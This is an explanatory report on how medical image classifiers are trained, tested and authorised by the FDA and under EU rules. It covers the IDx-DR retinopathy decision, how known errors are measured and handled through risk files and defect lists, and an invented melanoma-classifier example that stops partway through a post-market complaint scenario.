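# Approval standards for medical image classifiers, their known errors, and new training methods

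## Medical image classifiers, their errors and the routes to approval

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, sometimes just "disease" and "no disease", to an image such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina. Clinics use classifiers to screen for disease, flag urgent scans and point radiologists to suspicious areas. In the United States and the European Union, a company generally needs an outside review before it may sell one for diagnosis. Every classifier on the market makes some errors, and the manufacturer and reviewer usually know roughly how often before the first sale.

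In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes, which can lead to blindness). A clinic photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a negative result with advice to rescreen in 12 months. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the manufacturer meant it for clinics where no eye specialist looks at the images.

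### Training and testing

A developer building a similar classifier would start with a large number of labeled retinal photographs. The classifier is a formula, usually a neural network, with many adjustable numbers called weights. It turns the pixel values of a photograph into a probability *p* that the eye is diseased. The weights are random at first, so the initial probabilities are no better than guesses.

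Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the answers are from the labels. A common loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln *p* for an image labelled "disease" and −ln(1 − *p*) for an image labelled "no disease". If the eye is diseased, the loss is about 0.11 when the classifier gives *p* = 0.9 and about 2.30 when it gives *p* = 0.1. The training program averages the loss over a batch of images, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower that average, moves each weight a little in that direction, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Cross-entropy is still in ordinary use. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025) used forms of it for all its classification tasks.

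The loss differs from the number of errors because a probability becomes a label only at a cut-off, say 0.5. With that cut-off, a diseased eye at *p* = 0.45 is misclassified and one at *p* = 0.55 is classified correctly, although their losses (0.80 and 0.60) are not far apart. Because training lowers the average loss, it can improve the predictions on thousands of images and still leave a few on the wrong side of the cut-off, and developers often stop training at that point.

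Developers also keep some of the images out of training and use them to estimate how well the classifier will perform on new patients. Accuracy on the training images is weak evidence of that performance. A program that simply stored every training image with its label would label all of them correctly but could not label a new patient's image, and neural networks with enough weights can come close to this kind of memorising.

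MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images that researchers use to compare methods, shows the usual arrangement. Its retinal dataset has 1,600 photographs, and *MedMamba* (2024) lists the division: 1,080 for training, 120 for validation and 400 for testing. The validation images serve for choices along the way, such as when to stop training, and the test images for the final estimate. Where an original dataset came without a separate test set, as *MedMNIST v2* (2021) explains, the compilers turned its official validation images into the test set and divided the remainder nine to one. (Regulators use the word "validation" in another sense, for the testing of the finished device.)

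A test set gives an estimate of a classifier's performance for patients like those in it. If all the photographs came from one make of camera, the result would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs with another make. The estimate is also less precise when the test set has fewer cases. A classifier that finds 90 of 100 diseased eyes has an observed detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 94%.

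### Measuring errors

Researchers count a classifier's errors by comparing its output with a reference standard, the method used to determine the correct answers. This is often a panel of experts or a more thorough examination. In the IDx-DR trial, the researchers compared the software's output with what the University of Iowa (2018) called the gold standard diagnostic for the disease. For AEYE-DS, a later retinal classifier, more than one reader at an independent reading centre determined the correct answers, according to the consultancy Innolitics's database of FDA decisions.

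Rule-based software extracted the training labels for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two of the large public chest X-ray collections, from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such software as unreliable on negations ("no evidence of pneumonia") and hedged findings ("cannot exclude effusion"). So when a classifier disagrees with a training label, the label may be wrong.

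Sensitivity and specificity summarise the errors of a two-label classifier. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it classifies as healthy. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reported that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 89.5% in a trial of more than 900 adults with diabetes. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 (an invented figure) have the disease at the level the software is meant to detect. At those rates, the software would detect about 175 of the 200 and miss about 25, sending them home for a year. It would also unnecessarily refer about 84 of the other 800 to a specialist.

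Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches more diseased eyes but also refers more healthy ones. A single accuracy figure does not show how often each mistake occurs. If one patient in ten is ill, a program that always answers "no disease" is 90% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

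### In what sense an error is known

A training error is a wrong answer on a training image. The developer can find these errors by running the finished classifier on the training set and listing the images it gets wrong. Each listed image comes from a past patient, and the developer already had its label.

A test error is a wrong answer on an image that the developer kept out of training. Whoever holds the test set can list these errors too, but they are mainly used to estimate an error rate. From the IDx-DR trial, the manufacturer and the FDA knew that the software would miss about one in eight people with the disease, but not which ones. Sometimes the list also shows a pattern, such as most misses coming from blurred photographs, which is more useful to the manufacturer than a rate.

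Most errors in clinical use go unnoticed when they happen because nobody checks each result against a reference standard, which is the work the software is meant to save. A patient with a false negative goes home, and the error is discovered later, if at all, through symptoms, the next screening, a complaint or an audit. False positives are discovered sooner because a specialist sees the patient.

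A device's "known errors" can mean a list of particular misclassified images, a measured error rate, a pattern of failure or a reported incident. Much of the argument about approval depends on which of these a writer means.

### When software is a medical device, and how it reaches the market

In US law, whether a classifier is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended use. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines devices to include products intended for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. A retinal classifier on a researcher's computer therefore becomes a device only when the same code is sold for screening patients. In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition, but not software that analyses medical images. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025)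 uses the term "AI-enabled device" for any device that uses one or more models to serve its intended purpose.

The FDA sorts devices by risk into classes I, II and III, and a manufacturer takes one of three main routes.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate does not have to contain AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that it usually decides within 90 days, though the median AI device of 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, partly because the FDA counts only its own review days. Many 510(k) applications contain no new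 clinical trial, but some do, and AEYE-DS used this route in 2022 with a study of 531 people. The study required sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%, and Innolitics reports results of 92.98% and 91.36%.

De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. The manufacturer must show that general controls (the duties that apply to all devices), alone or with special controls written for that type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later devices of that type can cite the device as a predicate in a 510(k). BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted that IDx-DR, which took this route, became such a predicate.

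Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for class III devices, which carry the highest risk. The manufacturer must provide evidence, typically from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on its similarity to another product. PAPNET, a system for rescreening cervical smears, obtained premarket approval in 1995 and is generally considered the first AI-enabled device that the FDA allowed onto the market.

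Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" only a premarket approval application. "Authorise" covers all three, and in everyday use "approve" does too.

In the European Union, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on its own device to declare that it meets the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, and no central agency approves devices as the FDA does. For all but the lowest-risk software, a notified body must first audit the manufacturer's quality system and examine its technical documentation. National authorities designate these bodies, many of which are private companies. The regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa at least, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. The manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but it must show that its own product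 meets the regulation's safety and performance requirements.

### How many devices there are

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, breaks them down:

| | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-enabled devices | 1,614 | 100% |
| Radiology | 1,230 | 76% |
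| By 510(k) | 1,553 | 96% |
| By De Novo | 40 | 2.5% |
| By premarket approval | 21 | 1.3% |

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted an average of two device authorisations a year up to 2015 and 264 a year from 2023 to 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and then fell to 77.5%.

The total is a rough guide to the size of the field, not a count of image classifiers. Each entry is an authorisation, so a product authorised twice under separate submission numbers appears twice. The FDA warns on its web page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. Some radiology entries are also for software that plans procedures or measures structures rather than classifying images.

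### Law, guidance and standards

Critics who call the "standards" for these devices outdated may be talking about any of three kinds of text, which differ in force.

In the United States, manufacturers must comply with the Act and with the regulations that the FDA makes under it, including the special controls for each type of class II device. On 30 November 2026 the FDA published a final order setting special controls for software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists algorithm failure and false positives among the risks that these controls address.

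FDA guidance is not binding. It describes what the agency currently thinks a good application should contain, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA's 2025 draft defines "should" in guidance as "suggested or recommended, but not required". The draft carries even less weight than a final text, since every page is marked "Not for Implementation". Companies still tend to follow guidance closely, because otherwise they must persuade reviewers that their alternative is as good. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

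Non-governmental bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards. ISO 14971, on managing the risks of medical devices, is the most important here. Using the standards is voluntary in principle, but the FDA recognises many of them, and a manufacturer can support part of its application by declaring that it conforms to one. In the EU, a product that conforms to a standard the European Commission has listed for this purpose is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement.

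A new training method might give the FDA reason to rewrite a guidance document, which it can do on its own authority. But barring a whole group of devices that meet the current statutory test would probably require new regulations or an act of Congress.

### The dispute

Several parties say that the present rules no longer fit, for different reasons. The mathematician Bo Deng of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln holds that developers can now train classifiers without any error on the training data. *Error-free Training for MedMNIST Datasets* (Deng, 2026) therefore concludes that conventionally trained classifiers "should not be approved for clinical use" and that some regulatory standards are outdated. Mesko's concern is that a model that goes on learning may perform differently in practice than it did in the tests before approval. Generative models raise a further problem, and in August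 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to assess devices that contain them. Critics also disagree about how much evidence regulators should require. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, finds the demands far too low and wants proof of benefit to patients. The Australian company Harrison.ai found them too heavy for some radiology software and asked the FDA to exempt manufacturers that already had a related device on the market, in return for monitoring after sale, according to 康 (2026), in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*. The FDA refused in April 2026. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

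## The regulators' position: errors are acceptable when measured and outweighed by benefit

The FDA judges an image classifier mainly by how well the finished product performs on patients whose images played no part in its development. Reviewers want to know how many cases it will miss and how many false alarms it will raise. If the expected benefit to patients outweighs the harm from those mistakes, the agency can allow the device onto the market, even if the device misclassifies some of its training images.

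### The case for judging the finished device

A device can help or harm patients only through the answers it gives in the clinic. Suppose two retinal classifiers each detect 90% of diseased eyes and clear 90% of healthy ones in the same large trial, but one made no errors on its training images and the other made 200. A new patient runs about the same risk of a wrong result with either. The 200 images came from past patients and were already labeled, so rejecting the second classifier for those errors would protect nobody. If error-free training does produce better classifiers, they should also do better in trials, and their manufacturers can cite those results.

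A trial can also measure the effects of factors that training does not change. In a screening clinic, the result depends partly on the camera, its operator and whether the patient's pupil is wide enough for a clear photograph. Even a classifier that makes no errors on stored images cannot help a patient whose photograph is too blurred to analyse.

Training results are easy to manipulate, too, because the manufacturer chooses the training images. The company could reach zero errors by deleting the difficult images, or by using a network large enough to memorise every training image. Cheating is much harder on test images that the developers have never seen.

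Finally, under a zero-error rule, regulators would compare the device with a perfect one, when the real alternative may be no examination. Software that finds seven out of eight diseased patients could be a large improvement for people who would otherwise not see an eye specialist. The regulator has to make this argument separately for each device because it depends on how good the existing care is.

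All of this assumes a good trial. An error rate measured in a small or unrepresentative test could be badly wrong, and most of what the FDA asks of manufacturers is meant to prevent that.

### What the two legal tests require

A device that takes the premarket approval or De Novo route must offer "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the FDA decides this by weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness, considering the people the device is intended for and the conditions of use described in its labeling. This test assumes that devices carry some risk.

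The regulation under this statute, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), is more explicit. It finds reasonable assurance that a device is safe when the probable benefits outweigh any probable risks, provided the device comes with adequate directions and warnings. For effectiveness, it requires clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population, rather than a correct answer for every patient.

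No trial could prove that a classifier makes zero errors. Even if it correctly classified all 300 diseased cases in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Congress also requires the FDA to consider the least burdensome appropriate way of evaluating effectiveness when it decides what clinical data a premarket approval needs.

The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how reviewers weigh benefits against risks. They consider the type, size and duration of the benefit, and how likely a patient is to receive it. For a diagnostic device, the benefit might be earlier diagnosis or the identification of patients who will respond to a treatment. A large benefit to a small group can outweigh the risks, while a small benefit may need to reach many people to do so. De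 Novo devices may need to offer less benefit than others because their risks are low to moderate.

Under that guidance, a "probable risk" generally has to rest on valid scientific evidence, and theoretical risks do not count. Someone who wanted the FDA to refuse a classifier because of its training errors would therefore have to show that those errors lead to harm in new patients. The FDA also accepts that a decision made when a device was the first of its kind, or the only option, may no longer be right for a similar device later. If a new training method produced measurably better classifiers, reviewers could therefore expect more of later De Novo and premarket approval applicants without any change in the law.

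Most AI devices, however, take the 510(k) route, which requires "substantial equivalence" to a predicate device. The comparison includes performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so the FDA judges a new device's errors partly against the predicate's. If the predicate misses one diseased patient in eight, a new device that misses about as many can still be substantially equivalent.

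Substantial equivalence is a weak point in the regulators' position. It can stop a new device from being clearly worse than an old one, but it does not require error rates to fall as the technology improves. The pressure to improve has to come from competitors, customers or new special controls.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to show

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is the agency's fullest account of the evidence it wants. Much of the guidance is about ensuring that tests measure a device's performance accurately.

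In the draft, the FDA asks that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data, and that developers have no access to the test data. This is stricter than the usual practice of splitting one image collection into training and test sets. If a hospital photographed all its diseased cases with one instrument, or laid a ruler beside each melanoma, a classifier may learn to recognise the instrument or the ruler instead of the disease. It would then do well on test images from that hospital, which contain the same clue, and fail elsewhere.

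The agency generally considers a single site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A manufacturer that relies on foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. Developers may clean their training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, but they should process test data only in ways that match real use. Otherwise a manufacturer could drop difficult cases from the test and report better results than clinics would see.

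In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard and how they handled unclear cases. If the standard depends on clinicians' judgements, the FDA also asks how many clinicians took part, how qualified they were, what they saw, how much their readings varied and how the manufacturer resolved disagreements. The reliability of an error count depends on the reference standard, and experts often disagree about medical images.

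Manufacturers should set the criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically. They should give a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they sell. Without that explanation, a company could adjust the model after seeing the test results and still quote those results.

The type of study depends on who makes the decision. If software works without a doctor's interpretation, the FDA may give more weight to how it performs on its own. If it assists a radiologist, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read the same kind of images with and without the software. Software that makes many errors could still be useful if radiologists catch them, and accurate software could do harm if they trust it too much.

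The FDA also asks for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, since a device can perform well overall but poorly in one group. The label should describe all known limitations of the device. The draft gives the example of a training set with only a few patients who had a rare presentation of a disease, which users might want to know when the software suggests that diagnosis.

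The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to describe how they trained their model, but it sets no pass mark for training. The description should cover the optimisation method, the loss function, the learning rate and any regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely). The draft also asks for a summary of training performance, such as curves showing how the loss fell, and for details of any pre-trained model. The description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model.

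A reviewer could therefore learn that a classifier still made errors on its training images. But the FDA's recommendations on model development set no limit on such errors and favor no method that removes them. The agency wants the information to understand how the device works and spot possible biases and limitations. It is at least as worried about models that fit their training data too well, and warns that they can become "over-trained" on features specific to a scanner, a clinic or a group of patients.

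The agency is stricter about training data. According to MedTech Dive (2026), Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that all AI algorithms must be trained on data that reflects the intended population.

The FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and has been slow to finish it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version only on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. Tarver said in April that staff were working through the comments. On 1 October 2026 the FDA put the final version on the A-list for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Taylor noted that the agency also invited comments on its priorities until 30 November.

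By early December the FDA had not finalized the draft. A newer discussion paper by FDA staff, from August 2026, covers only generative models, so manufacturers of ordinary image classifiers still have to work from the draft. The draft's recommendations draw on the agency's experience of reviewing AI devices, and the IDx-DR decision shows that reviewers were already asking for much of this evidence seven years earlier.

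### The IDx-DR decision

IDx applied for De Novo classification of its retinal software, now called LumineticsCore, on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted the request on 11 April. Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* reports that the software was the first AI diagnostic system the agency had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which sets out the evidence and reasoning.

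For its trial, IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the study, the company sought out people with high blood sugar so that more participants would have serious disease.

The camera operators had never photographed eyes before. They took a four-hour course and received no further training during the study. At each visit, an operator photographed the patient's eyes, sent the images to the software and got a result. A professional photographer, who did not know that result, then took wider and more detailed pictures with a different camera and scanned the central retina.

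These went to an independent reading centre, where three experienced readers graded the photographs on an established severity scale and settled the grade by majority vote. They did not know the software's answers either. A patient counted as diseased if the worse eye reached level 35 on the scale, which is more than mild retinopathy, or had swelling in the central retina (macular oedema).

IDx had set goals in advance of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The summary relates these figures to regulatory requirements and to the number of patients the company expected to enrol. It does not calculate how much harm a 15% miss rate would do, or explain why 15% is acceptable but 20% is not.

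Of the 892 people who completed the procedures, 819 had both a usable result from the software and a grade from the reading centre. The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4% (95% confidence interval 81.9% to 92.9%). It gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5% (86.9% to 93.1%).

Sensitivity and specificity both exceeded their goals, which were 85% and 82.5%. The whole interval for specificity lies above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true sensitivity could have been a little under the goal. The analysis also left out 35 people whose images the reading centre had not fully graded. Under the extreme assumption that all of them had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the goal.

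The software detected every patient at level 43 or above on the retinopathy scale, so the cases it missed on that scale were milder. It did less well on macular oedema, which can threaten sight. Readers of the detailed scans found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the software detected 16 of them.

IDx also photographed 24 people ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them, and nine times out of ten for the other. This suggests that changing the operator or camera rarely changes the answer, but also that when the software misses a case, an immediate repeat will probably miss it again.

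The table shows what the trial's rates would mean for 1,000 people screened in clinics, if 100 of them had more than mild retinopathy and the software gave a result for all 1,000. The ranges come from the confidence intervals.

| | Expected number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and detected | 87 | 82–93 |
| Diseased and missed | 13 | 7–18 |
| Not diseased, negative result | 806 | 782–838 |
| Not diseased, referred anyway | 94 | 62–118 |

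About 181 people would receive a referral, and slightly more than half of them would not have the disease. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct. The share of correct positives is lower in this example because only one person in ten has the disease, compared with almost one in four in the trial, so more healthy people could receive false alarms. A negative result would be right about 98.5% of the time.

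In the trial, about 4% of patients got no result because the software rejected their images as inadequate, even after repeated attempts. Of 38 such patients, ten had the disease. Under the label's instructions, clinics should retest these patients at once or refer them to an eye specialist. If they do, the failure causes a delay but should not leave the disease undetected.

No ophthalmologist working alone examined the same patients, so the trial cannot show whether the software misses more or less than a specialist would. The reading centre's three graders do not provide that comparison, because they had better pictures and decided by majority vote.

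The software is easier to compare with the care that patients were actually getting. An FDA official said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor each year. If the 100 diseased patients saw an eye doctor at that rate, a doctor who never made a mistake would find 50 of them in a year. The software would find as many if clinics screened about 57% of the patients, and 87 if they screened everyone. This calculation is rough, and finding the disease only helps patients who then go to the specialist and get treatment. The trial did not track whether they did.

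The FDA regarded false negatives as the main risk because they can delay treatment. It accepted this risk because the measured accuracy was high, retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and later screenings would offer further chances to find it. Some of the missed patients would also see an eye specialist at their regular yearly examination. A false positive would lead to an examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. The FDA concluded that wider access to screening and the chance of treatment in time to save sight outweighed these risks.

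The argument that yearly examinations can correct the software's misses does not hold for the many patients who skip them, and those patients are largely why the software is valuable. Some may take a negative result as a reason not to go. Catching a miss in these patients depends almost entirely on the next screening, and so on whether the clinic calls them back. The FDA required a warning that patients must receive follow-up care, but the warning does not ensure that they attend.

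**The special controls.** The decision created a new device type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", and special controls that apply to every later product of that type. The manufacturer must:

- analyse the software's possible hazards and document its algorithms;
- test sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals;
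- measure how much results vary with the user and the camera;
- train users and test whether the training works;
- specify which later technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- put the trial results and warnings about their interpretation in the labeling.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity and include no rule about training errors. IDx's software documentation listed unresolved anomalies, as is usual. The FDA required all makers of this device type to measure and disclose errors, but left each applicant to argue how many were acceptable.

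Later versions of the software used the 510(k) route. For one of them, according to Innolitics, the manufacturer submitted software checks and a usability study, and referred to the 2018 trial instead of supplying new clinical data. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%, almost the same as four years earlier.

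AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx's product, joined the same device type in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists a lower sensitivity goal and a higher specificity goal than IDx's, and the product comfortably exceeded both. Its results were better than those of the older IDx product, but the legal minimum did not change and the older product remained on sale. This fits the regulators' view that better methods will show up in trials, and also the complaint that substantial equivalence does not require anyone to adopt them.

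### Who bears the errors

A sensitivity of 87% is an average. The 13 missed patients in the example could be a random selection of the 100, or most of them could belong to one ethnic group, come from one clinic or have an unusual form of the disease. The overall rate would be the same in each case, but the device might be unacceptable for some patients. Critics can fairly object that a tolerated error rate balances one person's lost sight against another's benefit without accounting for who they are.

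The FDA considers a device's performance in subgroups as well as its average performance. In its 2025 draft, the agency writes that poor performance in a subgroup "could make the device unsafe for use in those groups". It may then narrow the intended population, and it can also require the label to describe the limitation. The FDA's benefit-risk guidance also allows approval only for the subgroups that benefit, though the agency concedes that in some cases nobody can identify them in advance.

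Innolitics reports that the IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar or site on sensitivity. This is some evidence against a large disparity, but there were only 25 misses across all groups. About 29% of participants were African American. If they had the disease as often as the others, about 57 of them had it, and an observed sensitivity of 87% in a group of that size has a confidence interval from roughly 76% to 94%. Only 1.6% of participants were Asian, which would mean three or four diseased patients, too few for a useful estimate.

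The draft guidance would not fully solve this. If a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA asks for enough patients in it to support a statistical conclusion. Otherwise it asks only for "reasonable numbers", so that the results have some meaning. Requiring a conclusive result for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and camera would make trials enormous and delay devices that might help those groups. But a manufacturer can satisfy the draft and still not know whether its device misses twice as many cases in one group as in another.

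Eliminating training errors would not resolve the objection either. A classifier with no training errors can still fail more often on new patients from a group that was rare in its training data, and only a test with enough of those patients would reveal this. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for larger, more varied trials and monitoring after sale than for a limit on training errors.

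## What manufacturers must do about a fault they already know of

A trial sometimes shows a pattern in a classifier's misses. For example, it may do badly on images from a certain camera model or on an unusual form of the disease. Regulators may still approve a device with such a fault, but the company has to estimate the harm the fault could do, reduce that harm where possible, and justify leaving the rest.

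Suppose a company has built a classifier for family doctors, who photograph a patient's skin lesion and get the answer "suspicious" or "not suspicious". In the trial, the software detects 364 of 400 melanomas, a sensitivity of 91%, which beats the company's goal of 85%. But 20 of the melanomas were amelanotic, meaning that they had little or no pigment and looked pink instead of brown or black. The software found only 8 of those 20, compared with 356 of the other 380. (The company and its figures are invented.)

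### The risk file

The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) asks for a risk management file and refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 for the method. ISO 14971 gives no figure for acceptable risk, so each manufacturer sets its own criteria. It writes them down before evaluating any risk, because otherwise it could choose criteria that its product already met.

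The company then lists the hazards, or potential sources of harm, and works out how each could harm a patient. Here the hazard is a false "not suspicious" result. It becomes a hazardous situation when a patient with melanoma goes home reassured, and the harm occurs if the cancer spreads before anyone treats it. Under ISO 14971 this analysis covers normal operation as well as breakdowns, so the company must include the missed melanomas even if the software works as designed.

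Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Companies often split the probability into the chance that the hazardous situation arises (P₁) and the chance that it then leads to harm (P₂). Suppose doctors use the software on 100,000 lesions a year, 50 of which are amelanotic melanomas. If it misses 60% of these melanomas, as in the trial, 30 patients a year get false reassurance, and P₁ is 30 in 100,000, or 0.0003. If the delay seriously harms one in five of those patients, P₂ is 0.2. The probability of serious harm is then 0.0003 × 0.2 = 0.00006 per lesion, or six patients a year.

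That estimate rests on only 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 22% to 61%, so the software might miss from 19 to 39 of the 50. The FDA warns that an unrealistically low estimate of the probability of software failure can lead a company to choose the wrong safety measures. Where a worst-case estimate is appropriate, the FDA recommends setting the probability of failure to 1. In the example, the company would assume the software misses all 50 and seriously harms ten patients a year.

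If the risk exceeds the company's criteria, the company must try to reduce it, first by changing the design, such as by retraining the classifier with more photographs of amelanotic melanomas. Protective measures are the second priority. For example, the software could check each lesion for pigment and, if it finds almost none, withhold any negative result and advise a referral. Warnings and user training come last, because a warning protects a patient only if the doctor reads it and remembers it at the right moment.

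If the company adds the pigment check and tests show that it would catch 24 of the 30 yearly misses, the residual risk is six misses and about one seriously harmed patient a year. The company must verify that the check works and look for new risks it creates. Many harmless spots are pink, so the check will send more healthy people to dermatologists.

The company compares the residual risk with its criteria. If the risk is still too high and cannot be reduced further, the company can go ahead only if it documents that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. It must also judge all the residual risks together, since several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one.

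In 2023 the American and British standards bodies AAMI and BSI published a companion guide, 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the same process and describes additional hazards typical of such software, including incomplete data, bias, and users who trust the answers too much. A company following it would check whether its training photographs include enough amelanotic melanomas, and might find the fault before the trial. Neither document sets a maximum number of training errors.

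### The list of known defects

IEC 62304, the main international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, requires the manufacturer to write a report on each problem found, investigate its cause and assess whether it affects safety. The manufacturer must then either request a change to the software or record why it will take no action. Before release, it must document the anomalies that remain and make sure that none of them contributes to an unacceptable risk.

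The FDA asks for a similar list in every application that includes device software. It defines an anomaly as "any condition that deviates from the expected behavior". What counts as expected can come from the company's own specifications and design documents, from technical standards or from the needs of users. An unresolved anomaly is a defect that the manufacturer has chosen to leave in place because of a reasoned judgement about the risk. The agency recommends five items for each entry. For the skin classifier, an entry might look like this:

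| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The software missed 12 of 20 amelanotic melanomas in the trial |
| How the company found it and, where possible, the root cause | Staff sorted the misses by lesion type; only 60 of 40,000 training photographs showed such melanomas |
| Effect on safety and effectiveness, including how people use the device | A false negative can delay treatment; doctors may also overlook pink lesions themselves |
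| Outcome of the evaluation | Acceptable with the pigment check and a warning |
| Risk-based reason for not fixing it | Too few photographs exist for reliable retraining, and the pigment check removes most of the risk |

The reason in the last row has to fit the company's risk management plan. A launch date or the cost of a repair would not be enough. Where appropriate, the company should also tell users how to work around the defect. For example, it could state on the skin classifier's label that doctors should not rely on a negative result for a pink or colourless lesion.

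### Is a misclassified image an anomaly?

Under the FDA's definition, a single misclassified image is arguably not an anomaly. Manufacturers normally write performance requirements as rates. If the requirement is a sensitivity of at least 85%, a classifier that misses 36 of 400 melanomas meets it, and each miss is an expected kind of result. On this argument, the software has an anomaly only if its overall rate falls below the requirement.

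But the definition also mentions user needs, and a doctor needs the right answer for each patient. IEC 62304 defines an anomaly even more broadly, to include departures from "someone's perceptions or experiences". On this reading, every wrong answer is an anomaly, and every training error the developer has seen is a known defect left in the product. This gives some legal support to people who would refuse devices with training errors.

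Listing every misclassified training image would make the list much less useful. For a classifier with 99% accuracy on 40,000 training images, the list would have 400 entries. The company could rarely identify the root cause of an individual error, and it would give the same reason for leaving most of them uncorrected. Doctors could do nothing with a list of photographs of past patients. Even if every error had to be listed, the FDA would not have to refuse the device, because manufacturers may leave anomalies unresolved if they can justify the risk.

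A pattern of errors fits the list much better. The company can describe the missed amelanotic melanomas, find a likely cause, estimate the harm and give doctors a way to avoid it. An ordinary programming fault also fits the list. If the software swapped the red and blue values in photographs from one camera, the resulting errors would be anomalies even if overall sensitivity stayed above 85%.

Because the manufacturer writes the requirements, a company that specifies only an overall sensitivity can argue that its classifier has no anomaly, however badly it does on one type of lesion. The risk file closes most of this gap, since ISO 14971 covers known hazards whether or not the software meets its specification. A reviewer who sees a pattern of errors in the trial results but no matching hazard in the file has good reason to ask for an explanation.

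### From complaint to recall

The FDA's software guidance covers premarket applications, and other US rules apply after the sale. Suppose that eight months after launch, a doctor writes to the manufacturer that the software labeled a pale lump "not suspicious". The lump was a melanoma, and it had reached a lymph node by the time surgeons removed it. The pigment check gave the wrong result because the photograph had a brown tint.

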